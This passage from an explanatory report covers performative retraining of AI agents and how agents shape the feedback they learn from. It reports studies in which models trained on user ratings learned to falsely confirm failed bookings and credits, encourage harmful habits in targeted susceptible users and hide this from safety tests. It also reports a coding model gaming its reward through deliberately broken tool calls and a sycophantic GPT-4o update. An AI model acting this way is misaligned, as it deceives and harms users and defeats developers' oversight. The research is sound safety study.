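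#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The distribution of data must not change too much when the model changes, which they express as

W₁( D(θ), D(θ′) ) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference between the two success rates. The constant ε is the sensitivity. For the support agent, it is 0.25, the drop in the credits' success rate per unit increase in their share.

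The loss must also be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data. Finally, it must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ everywhere. Retraining converges if

ε < μ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/μ. For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining fails without it. In one of these cases, the loss is linear in the parameter, and retraining moves the parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity.

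The support agent has this problem, because its average reward on a fixed log is a straight line in the share of credits. The best response to any log is therefore all credits or none, apart from exact ties. A penalty on unequal shares adds the missing curvature. Suppose the developer subtracts (λ/2)(c² + e²) from the average reward, where c and e are the shares of credits and explanations, and escalations stay at 1%. The condition becomes 0.25 < 2λ, so λ must exceed 0.125:

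| λ | Share of credits in successive rounds | Where it settles | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30%, 99%, 13%, 99% | Alternates | 0.528 and 0.618 |
| 0.25 | 30%, 70%, 50%, 60%, 55% | 56% | 0.619 |
| 1 | 30%, 55%, 51%, 52% | 52% | 0.623 |

These figures assume that customers adjust fully between rounds and that the developer measures success rates exactly. The larger penalties do better here because they pull the agent towards an even split, which happens to be closer to the best share than 70% is. None of them reaches the baseline's 0.6295.

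If users' responses jump at some threshold, no finite sensitivity describes the change, and there may be no stable point. Suppose credits succeed 70% of the time until half of all complaints receive one, and 50% of the time from then on. Retraining on the log would increase the share of complaints that receive credits whenever it was below half and reduce it whenever it was above, so retraining would never settle.

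The finite-sample version of the theorem, which applies when the data distribution is estimated from samples, requires ε < μ/2β and a number of samples per round that grows with 1/(εδ)^m, where ε is the sensitivity, δ is the accuracy and m is the number of values recorded per case. With ε = 0.25, δ = 0.1 and m = 5, that is about 100 million samples per round, ignoring constants.

#### How good a stable point is

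Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable point and any optimum by 2Lε/μ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. For the support agent with λ = 1, the bound allows a gap of 25 percentage points in the share of credits, but the actual gap between the stable share and the best share under the same penalty is about 5 points. With λ = 0.25, the bound allows a gap of 99 points, which rules nothing out. Without a penalty, μ is zero, so there is no bound, and the gap is 35 points.

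Methods that seek stable points can even converge to the worst choice, the point with the highest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where this happens for sensitivities between μ/(2β) and μ/β. In a similar example, suppose the support agent could also send a short guide that customers find more helpful as it becomes familiar. If a share c of customers gets the guide, it beats an explanation by 0.3c for each of them, at a total cost of 0.2c². The real gain is therefore 0.3c² − 0.2c² = 0.1c², which is largest when every customer gets the guide.

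If half of customers get the guide, its logged advantage is 0.15. Retraining treats this advantage as fixed, maximises 0.15c − 0.2c², where c is the share of customers who get the guide, and cuts that share to 37.5%. The guide then becomes less familiar and its advantage falls to 0.11, so the next round cuts the share to 28%. With repeated retraining, the share converges to zero, where the gain is smallest.

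*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) widens the range of learners known to reach stability. It proves that any online algorithm converges to performative stability, whatever the form of the users' response, if its total regret (the extra loss compared with the best single choice in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result makes a stable outcome more likely for a developer who updates often and in small steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good, as the 70% share of credits shows.

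### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal and colleagues extend the theory to agents that make sequences of decisions. In their example with one situation and two actions, a stable policy earns less than the optimal one. If a policy takes action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ. Always taking b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Taking action a 25% of the time earns an average of 1/2 + ε/8, because doing so makes b more rewarding. With ε = 0.2, the stable policy earns 0.5 per step and the optimal policy earns 0.525.

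#### What the penalty restores

They work with occupancy measures, which give the discounted number of times the agent is expected to take each action in each situation. Expected return is a straight line in these numbers, so retraining can alternate as the support agent did. They therefore subtract (λ/2)‖d‖², where d is the occupancy measure, and prove that retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

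λ > 12|X|^{3/2} · (2ε_r + 5|X|ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here |X| is the number of situations, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities.

The support agent has one situation and one step, so γ is 0. Its reward sensitivity is about 0.18 when measured as a change in both shares together, and the formula requires a λ of 4.2. That is about 34 times the 0.125 needed for retraining in this example. At 4.2, the penalty outweighs the evidence, so the agent splits complaints almost evenly between credits and explanations.

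Longer tasks require a much larger penalty. With 25 situations, a discount of 0.95 and the same reward sensitivity, λ would have to exceed 85 million, although no return can exceed 20. At that size, the developer's choice of penalty would in effect determine the policy. The theorem is mainly useful qualitatively, since it links convergence to weaker user responses, stronger penalties and shorter horizons.

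The bound on performance is also loose. The converged policy can fall short of the performatively optimal one by an amount that includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)^{14/3}, which is about 1.2 million when the discount factor γ is 0.95. The shortfall shrinks to zero as users' sensitivity falls to zero, so the method is sound when users barely react.

Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid where a second group of agents could override the learner's moves. Retraining converged only with a large enough penalty, and failed when the other agents responded too sharply to small changes. When the learner had samples instead of full knowledge of the environment, retraining came closer to the stable policy as the number of recorded runs increased.

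#### The overlap it needs

When a developer retrains an agent from logs, each round is an offline learning problem, and the evidence about the next policy has to come from data collected under the deployed one. Mandal and colleagues assume that the best policy in the changed environment visits each situation–action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does, where B is a constant. The number of samples required grows with B².

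The released credit policy breaks this assumption. Once customers have adjusted, the best response is to explain charges, but the deployed policy never does, so no finite B exists. If the policy still explained charges 5% of the time, B would be about 19. Under the penalty with λ = 0.25, no action's share more than roughly doubles between rounds, so B is about 2.3 and the required data is about 65 times smaller than in the 5% case. The penalty helps both by preventing large jumps and by keeping every action in the log.

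#### Users who adjust gradually

The basic theory assumes that the environment reaches its new state as soon as the developer deploys a policy. Rank and colleagues study gradual adjustment instead. If customers complete 30% of their remaining adjustment each month, as in the earlier example, the 99% credit policy performs as follows:

| Months after release | Credits' success rate | Agent's average |
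|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.586 |
| Fully adjusted | 0.5275 | 0.528 |

A check after one month would still show an improvement over the baseline of 0.6295. The average falls below the baseline in the second month, and credits don't do worse than explanations until the third.

Rank and colleagues study two ways to handle this delay. In delayed retraining, the developer keeps one policy for several rounds and retrains only on the last round's data, when users have mostly adjusted. Their new method, mixed delayed retraining, uses data from all of those rounds but takes more from recent ones, for example 1,000, 1,500 and 2,250 cases from three successive months. Their theory indicates that mixing reduces the data needed per round when the environment changes slowly, because older cases are then still informative. In grid-world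 tests with 20 runs per setting, mixed delayed retraining converged faster than both delayed retraining and retraining every round.

Waiting leaves customers under the policy for those months, even if it is bad. It also makes the overlap assumption stricter, because the deployed policy's data has to cover the later best response in every round of the waiting period.

#### Aiming for the optimum

According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025), earlier methods in this field all aimed for stable policies. One of these, by Pollatos and colleagues (2025), extends the approach to contaminated data. Handling contaminated data does not close the gap between stable and optimal policies, because the method would aim for the same stable policy even with clean data.

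Chen and Huang's own method deploys slightly different policies, uses their real performance to estimate the direction of improvement, and moves the policy that way. Each measurement already includes users' responses. For the support agent, shares of 30% and 40% both average 0.6295, so the estimated slope at 35% would be zero and the method would stop there.

This method provably reaches a performatively optimal policy, but for a modified problem that also rewards randomness in the agent's choices. The proof requires that users respond smoothly, that every policy visits every situation often enough, and that the weight on randomness is large relative to the users' response. When that weight is large, the optimum of the modified problem may be some distance from the one the developer wants.

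Measuring overall performance also takes a lot of data. Performance averages 0.6276 at a 25% share and 0.6301 at a 35% share. Detecting that difference at three standard errors would take about 670,000 complaints at each share, collected after customers had adjusted to that share.

Estimating the response takes much less data. The experiment described earlier needed a total of about 36,000 complaints. If the estimated slope is off by one standard error in either direction, the developer would choose a share between 30% and 45% instead of 35%, and the resulting average would be at most about 0.003 below the best. This shortcut works because the example has a single straight-line response, but a real agent may have many.

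### Forecasting from past changes

Sometimes an environment is already changing before the developer updates anything. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast a candidate's future performance in place of its average past performance:

1. Use importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past period.
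2. Fit a trend through these estimates.
3. Extend the trend to the period after release, and compute a confidence interval for the forecast.
4. Release the candidate only if the interval shows that it is good enough.

The interval comes from a wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of the trend's errors and refits the trend many times, then uses the spread of the results. Sengupta, who uses the same kind of test, notes that it tolerates uneven noise and occasional extreme values.

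Suppose a competitor's generous refunds make the support agent's credits less effective, so that their success rate falls by one percentage point a month, from 0.70 to 0.65 over six months. The candidate's estimated gain over the baseline is 0.052 when the log is pooled. The forecast gain is only 0.014 for month nine and disappears by month eleven.

But forecasting is much less precise than pooling. With 300 credits a month, the typical error is about 0.011 for the pooled success rate and about 0.037 for the month-nine forecast. The forecast's error is larger than the 0.02 by which credits are expected to beat explanations that month.

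#### When a trend can be extrapolated

A trend is a reasonable guide when its cause will continue after the release and doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The developer also needs enough periods of data to estimate the trend's shape, and should not forecast far beyond them. The competitor's refunds meet the conditions on the cause, but six months of data may be too little to estimate the shape.

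A forecast based on past trends misses customers' reaction to the agent, because the release itself causes that reaction. While the baseline is in place, 30% of complaints receive credits and their success rate stays at 0.70. The forecast is therefore also 0.70, but the release causes the rate to fall to 0.5275. Sengupta says the test was derived for changes from outside the system, and treats it as a heuristic when an agent's own updates cause the changes.

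*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak et al., 2022) covers changes that depend on past actions. It allows performance to change over time but assumes that the rule for how it changes stays fixed. For the support agent, the rule might be that credits' success rate moves 30% of the way each month towards a level set by the current share of credits. If the developer can estimate the rule, they can apply it to a new policy.

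This works only if past policies gave different shares of credits. With periods at 20%, 30% and 40%, the developer could fit the rule and make a plausible forecast for 50%, but 99% would be far outside the data. The rule also predicts this month's success rate from last month's measured rate, which is noisy. Ordinary regression on noisy inputs understates how much carries over from one month to the next, so the method corrects for this with instrumental-variable regression.

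### A release gate with a sensitivity term

Sengupta's 2026 system, SEA, attempts to include the response in the release decision itself. SEA keeps the language model frozen and lets the agent propose edits to its own harness. Its gate runs the old and new versions at the same time on the same tasks, then computes

LCB = CS_lower(R_new − R_old) − ε · W₁(R_new, R_old)

R_new and R_old are the sets of rewards for the new and old versions. CS_lower is a lower confidence bound (LCB) on the average gain that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. The gate accepts an edit if the LCB is at least −0.02. It also widens the bound when earlier results show a trend in the old version's performance, and it gives each new decision a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

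The second term should allow for the shift an edit causes. Sengupta sets ε to 0.1 by hand and acknowledges that the system has no guaranteed way to estimate it during use. He also says the statistical components are established but that their combination is unproven when the agent itself proposes the edits.

#### Why the term misses a later reaction

Both reward samples come from before the release, so they don't show how users react to it. The correction works only if a large difference between the samples predicts a large reaction, which the method does not guarantee.

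Suppose the support agent's developer could run both policies on the same complaints, for instance with accurately simulated customers. With rewards of 0 or 1, W₁ is the difference between the success rates, 0.069, and the correction is 0.1 × 0.069 = 0.0069. Subtracting the correction leaves a gain of about 0.062 for the credit policy. The gate would accept the policy after about 1,750 complaints at the earliest, and the agent's average would then fall by 0.102.

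A different update could raise the success rate of explanations from 0.60 to 0.70 by making them clearer. It also gains 0.069 and receives the same correction, although it gives customers no reason to file more complaints or value credits less. Before release, the two updates produce the same rewards and differ only in the agent's actions.

Choosing a larger ε doesn't solve the problem. When the new version does better on yes-or-no rewards, the corrected gain is (1 − ε) times the measured gain, so any ε below 1 leaves every gain positive and any ε above 1 turns every gain into a loss. A larger ε can raise the amount of evidence required for an update, but it can't separate edits that provoke a reaction from edits that don't.

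#### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

Perdomo and colleagues multiply the sensitivity by the distance between policies, whereas SEA's gate multiplies it by the distance between rewards. Using the distance between policies gives the correct result in the support example. The share of credits rises by 0.69, so with a sensitivity of 0.25 the success rate of credits falls by 0.1725. Since credits go to 99% of complaints, the average falls by 0.171. Subtracting this from the predicted gain of 0.069 gives −0.102, the actual change.

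The developer can turn this into a rough guarantee by using a cautious estimate of the sensitivity b. Moving the share of credits from 30% to c changes the average by

(c − 0.30) · (0.10 − b·c)

where 0.10 is the current gap between the success rates of credits and explanations. The earlier experiment measures b as 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.08, so the developer can be 95% confident that it is below about 0.39. At that value any increase in credits would lower the average, so the developer cannot certify an improvement. If a loss of 0.02 is acceptable, the share can rise to about 50%, where the real loss is 0.005. This guarantee assumes that the response is a straight line and treats the gap of 0.10 as exact.

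#### What SEA's experiments tested

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, where an agent fixes bugs and hidden tests check the fixes. He left this gate out of the runs of the full system because each of its scheduled rounds took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for all the other scheduled controllers combined. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 problems, and a control version without its algorithms solved 29.

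The gate ran by itself once and accepted no edits. With the default settings, the confidence bound in a first test on all 52 problems would be at least 0.4 below the measured gain, so only a very large improvement could pass.

That run was effectively a repeat of the control, yet it solved 36 problems. Sengupta correctly attributes the seven-problem difference between the two runs to chance. But that difference is larger than the full system's gain of five, so the gain could also be due to chance.

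The benchmark could not have tested the sensitivity term, because a bug in a fixed copy of a program doesn't change when the agent gets a new prompt. Testing the term would require users, or at least simulated users, who respond to the version the developer releases.

### Which guarantees survive

Guarantees about the agent's own actions don't depend on users' behaviour. If software blocks every disclosure of bank details without an identity check, the block works whether customers become more trusting or learn to exploit the agent. A rule that the agent can give credits for at most 50% of complaints also holds, although if complaints rose from 1,000 to 1,200 a month, the maximum number of credits would rise from 500 to 600. Guarantees about outcomes are weaker because they depend on how people respond.

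In the table, a guarantee "holds" if it remains valid when its other assumptions are met, "weakens" if it remains valid only under the extra condition given, and "fails" if it no longer applies, though the update may still turn out well.

| Guarantee | Assumption about users | Reaction within the conversation | Change carried into later sessions | Reaction to the policy | Outside drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
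| SPIBB | Same behaviour before and after release | Holds | Weakens: the log must include and cover customers' histories | Fails | Weakens: drift must affect both policies equally |
| Held-out test on old logs | Same behaviour before and after release | Holds | Weakens: same condition | Fails | Weakens: same condition |
| Two-Gate rule | The edit does not change which tasks users bring | Holds | Weakens: returning users must bring the same tasks | Fails | Weakens: the mix of tasks must stay the same |
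| Keeping some customers on the old policy | Each customer reacts only to their own version | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Convergence to a stable policy | Smooth, limited response that follows a fixed pattern | Holds | Weakens: users must have time to adjust | Holds, but only for stability | Fails |
| Convergence to an optimal policy | Smooth response, small relative to the weight on randomness | Holds | Weakens: users must have time to adjust | Holds for the modified objective | Fails |
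| Forecast from a trend | Change does not depend on the agent | Holds | Fails if the new policy changes what carries over | Fails | Holds while the trend continues |
| Forecast from past actions | Change follows a fixed rule | Holds | Holds if past policies varied enough | Weakens: the new policy must resemble past ones | Holds if the rule also covers the drift |
| SEA's gate | Reward differences before release predict the response | Holds for the paired test alone | Fails if the change appears after the test | Fails | Weakens: the adjustment for trends is a heuristic |
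| Fixed limits on the agent's actions | None | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

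## When the agent shapes the feedback it learns from

A certified update can harm customers even if they behave exactly as they did before the release. The guarantees about outcomes all concern the recorded reward, and the agent can influence the customer whose behaviour determines that reward. When it does, the developer still records the reward correctly, but a high reward no longer shows that the customer got good service.

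### A certified update that harms customers

Suppose the billing system sometimes refuses to post a credit. The support agent can then admit the error or tell the customer that the credit has gone through. A customer who believes the false confirmation has no reason to write again until the next bill arrives, several weeks later. The case stays closed for a week and earns a reward of 1. The table shows 1,000 complaints of this kind, separate from the earlier ones:

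| What the agent does after the refusal | Cases | Stayed closed for a week | Next bill correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | 850 | 340 (40%) | 510 (60%) |
| Says the credit has gone through | 150 | 135 (90%) | 15 (10%) |

The developer's log does not contain the last column. Both actions have more than 100 cases, so SPIBB can change both shares, and its candidate policy chooses the false confirmation every time. If a second log has the same counts, the held-out test estimates a gain of 0.425. The 95% lower bound is 0.315 under the normal approximation and 0.167 under Hoeffding's inequality, so the candidate passes easily.

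After the release, the recorded success rate rises from 47.5% to 90%, as the test predicted, but the share of customers with a correct next bill falls from 52.5% to 10%. A larger log would only give a more precise estimate of the recorded success rate, not of the share of correct bills.

Slower methods also raise the share of false confirmations. If the developer retrains the agent to imitate its closed cases, the share rises from 15% to 28% in the first round, then to 47% and 67% in the next two. SPIBB would hold the share steady if the log had fewer than 100 false confirmations, but not once the behaviour is common enough to count as well supported.

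### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour from users' ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeated this cycle:

1. Let the current model talk to 160 simulated users.
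2. Have another language model rate each reply from the user's point of view, on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. Treat the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, which gives ten of each.
4. Train the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single replies labelled good or bad.

The simulated users covered four settings:

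| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, such as gambling, and a wish for approval | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, made through a tool that always fails | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
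| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy. The model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid detection.

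The booking setting is most like the support agent. Users could not see the tool's error message, and they tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to confirm bookings that did not exist. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York, or to keep asking for details as if the tool had worked.

#### Targeting a small minority

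In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only a few such users. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice.

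The way step 3 selects examples probably contributed. Two percent of 160 users is about three people, and if the model pleases them enough, all three can be among the ten positive examples.

The model could learn to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. When the notes for the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to use the colour as its cue. When the two groups started with identical messages, the model had to work out the difference during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

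Like other rare harms, this one barely changes the average. Even if the reward measured good service perfectly, a policy could harm all of that 2% and stay within an allowed loss of 0.02. With a corrupted reward, the harm counts as a gain.

#### Evaluations and fixes that fell short

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users to please them. The scores often barely changed, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they no longer differed from the original model's. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

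Mixing safety examples into each round did not help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so the model looked safer while still encouraging harmful habits.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the variants they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed this behaviour more often than false confirmations, and users would find it harder to notice.

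When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so the models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning of such advice.

These experiments show that repeated training on ratings can produce deception and targeting, but they give little evidence of how often this would happen in practice. No real users took part. The booking tool failed every time, and trying a harmful activity in the advice setting always led to a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. They did find similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings taught models to mislead human annotators about whether answers were correct.

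### What later work confirmed and qualified

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful each model's replies to susceptible users were than its replies to the others. A language model scored the harm, and its scores agreed with those of three human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

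Selective harm appeared again, but larger models were safer only in therapy talk. The rank correlation between model size and selective harm was −0.84 in therapy talk, +0.81 in action advice and +0.72 in political questions. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. The link reversed only after they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at following explicit reasons for caution and at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

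Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark was a strong predictor in the advice setting (−0.87), but not a reliable one in the other two. The models' behaviour before training was no better a predictor. Three of the Qwen models started with no selective harm, and one of them ended up worse than the smallest models in the family.

The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same message, so training can only reinforce what the model already tends to say to that user. They argue that this preserves some of the original safety training. In support of this, two models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models the same size as those two showed little or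 no harm.

Williams and colleagues' version of KTO picks the best conversations from a large pool, where a rare harmful reply can stand out. Training on a production log is closer to this than to GRPO, because the developer selects unusually successful cases from thousands of customers. But Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so they did not compare the two methods directly.

### Cursor's production training

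Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its test suites and releases the new version if it finds no significant drop in performance.

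Training uses real users because people are harder to simulate than computers. The short cycle also keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior, which avoids some of the problems of learning from an old policy's logs.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two figures also depend on users noticing bad code, so they would improve if the model's mistakes became harder to spot.

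During this training, the model found two ways to avoid bad rewards:

| Exploit | Why it paid | Cursor's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a deliberately broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail | The system discarded examples with invalid tool calls | Count broken tool calls as negative examples |
| Asking clarifying questions in place of risky edits | The model received no penalty for code it did not write | Change the reward so that avoiding edits stops paying |

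The first exploit worked by deliberately causing missing feedback. The support agent could gain in the same way. Suppose it closes 90% of 600 easy complaints and 20% of 400 hard ones, for an average of 0.62. If it sent a broken tool call on every hard complaint and the system dropped those cases, the recorded average would rise to 0.90. The true average would fall to 0.54, because no customer with a hard complaint would get help.

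Cursor found the second exploit by monitoring the model's rate of code edits, which would otherwise have kept falling. A reward chart alone could have missed the exploit, because the behaviour kept the reward from dropping.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide than a simulation does, and that each exploit works like a bug report. This is a fair argument for software, because a programmer who gets a question instead of an edit can see that the work isn't done. But a billing customer can't check a promised credit until the next bill. Neither exploit involved misleading users, so these cases show that production training rewards exploiting loopholes, but they don't test whether users would catch deception.

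### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users can like a change that harms them, as happened with an OpenAI update in April 2025. The company released the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not establish how much the ratings contributed.

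Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded.

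By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the A/B results are good.

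OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting would catch flattery that users later dislike, but it would miss influence they never recognise.

### Do ratings show whether a conversation served the user?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Claude, looking for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

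They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had apparently adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average. When users had acted on the AI's words or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, ratings were well below average, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. Ratings therefore seem to fall when users notice the harm, but not when it leaves them satisfied.

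The comparison has limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People choose whether to rate, and the classifier makes mistakes. Each type of severe risk also appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in ordinary use.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence about cause. Compared with other replies, sycophantic ones raised people's ratings of quality by 0.38 on the study's scale and their intention to return by 0.51. They also made people more convinced that they were right (+1.08) and less willing to repair a conflict (−0.53). Training on the quality ratings would reinforce all of these effects.

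Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer and then used to supply rewards. Theirs was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful influence, choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of such influence much. A broader signal may therefore avoid the bias of raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without correcting it.

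### When the agent changes what people want

In the cases so far, the developer could in principle define good service. That becomes harder if the agent changes customers' preferences. Suppose the support agent learns to calm customers so well that they stop minding small wrong charges. They are satisfied afterwards, but beforehand they would have wanted their money back.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process by pairing each situation with a person's mental state, θ. This state determines how the person judges the agent's actions, and those actions can change it. The same action can then have a different reward before and after the change.

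In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. A system that adds up the rating he gives at each step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so the total is positive from the third step. The system should never influence Bob according to his original preferences, but always should according to his new ones, so no policy is best by both standards.

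The researchers compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores objections from before the influence |
| The person at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | Rules out helping them do better than that, and can still reward influence |
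| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays at once |
| A version of the person that the designer considers right | The designer has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the agent | Often allows only doing nothing |

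Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider ordinary training on human ratings closest to judging at the end, because raters judge a reply after seeing it. This lets the model win approval by any means that works on the rater.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't reliably remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose a conversation spent persuading a customer to accept wrong charges succeeds only 20% of the time, but raises the success rate of every later complaint from 63% to 80%. Over three complaints, including the first, persuasion yields an expected 1.80 successes, against 1.89 without it. Over four, it yields 2.60 against 2.52, so an agent that plans further ahead has more reason to manipulate. Clickbait has the opposite effect over time, because misleading headlines win clicks at once and lose trust later, so planning less far ahead favors them.

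Like safe policy improvement, the last rule in the table requires an update to do no worse than a reference, but it applies that test to every set of preferences the person might come to have. A developer could use the deployed agent as the reference and approve an update only if customers would accept it both before and after it influenced them. This would reject an update that calms customers into accepting wrong charges. It would also reject some influence that many people consider good, such as persuading a customer to give up a phone plan they like but cannot afford. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers can't avoid judging which influence is acceptable.

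### Remedies

#### Delayed outcomes

The support agent's developer could change the measure of success from "stays closed for a week" to "the next bill is correct". False confirmations would then score 0.10 and admissions of error 0.60, so SPIBB would produce a policy that always admits the error. The new measure works because it comes from the billing system, which the agent cannot change by what it says to the customer. A satisfaction survey after two months would be a weaker choice, because the agent could still influence the answers.

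Measuring longer-term outcomes takes time. If a developer released a new version every five hours, each version would have 144 successors before its 30-day results arrived. The developer would have to train on faster signals, use the 30-day measure as a check, and record which version handled each case. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and plans to learn from users' less frequent judgements of the finished work. Those judgements would reflect a more complete outcome but still depend on the user's opinion.

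#### Outside audits

Reviewers outside the conversation can judge it without having been flattered or reassured by the agent. They need the tool results as well as the transcript, because a false confirmation looks the same as a true one in the transcript.

The sample also has to be large enough to include the people at risk. If 2% of customers are susceptible, a random sample needs 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and about 5,000 to include 100. Language models can screen more conversations than people can. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models recognised harmful replies in the therapy and political settings but often missed the subtler ones in the booking and advice settings.

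A developer can also replay the same complaint with different customer notes and check whether the agent's answer changes when it should not. This test finds targeting only if the developer varies the right detail, which could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

Experiments with volunteers can measure influence directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes such experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The researchers recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Some of the decisions had real stakes. The results don't depend on whether participants liked the model, but the experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat for every update.

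Developers should use the audit to decide whether to release an update and keep it out of the training reward. When Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter the training data, the booking model learned a form of influence that the judge missed. Testing many candidates until one passes would also select for behavior the audit misses, but more slowly.

#### Constraints kept apart from the reward

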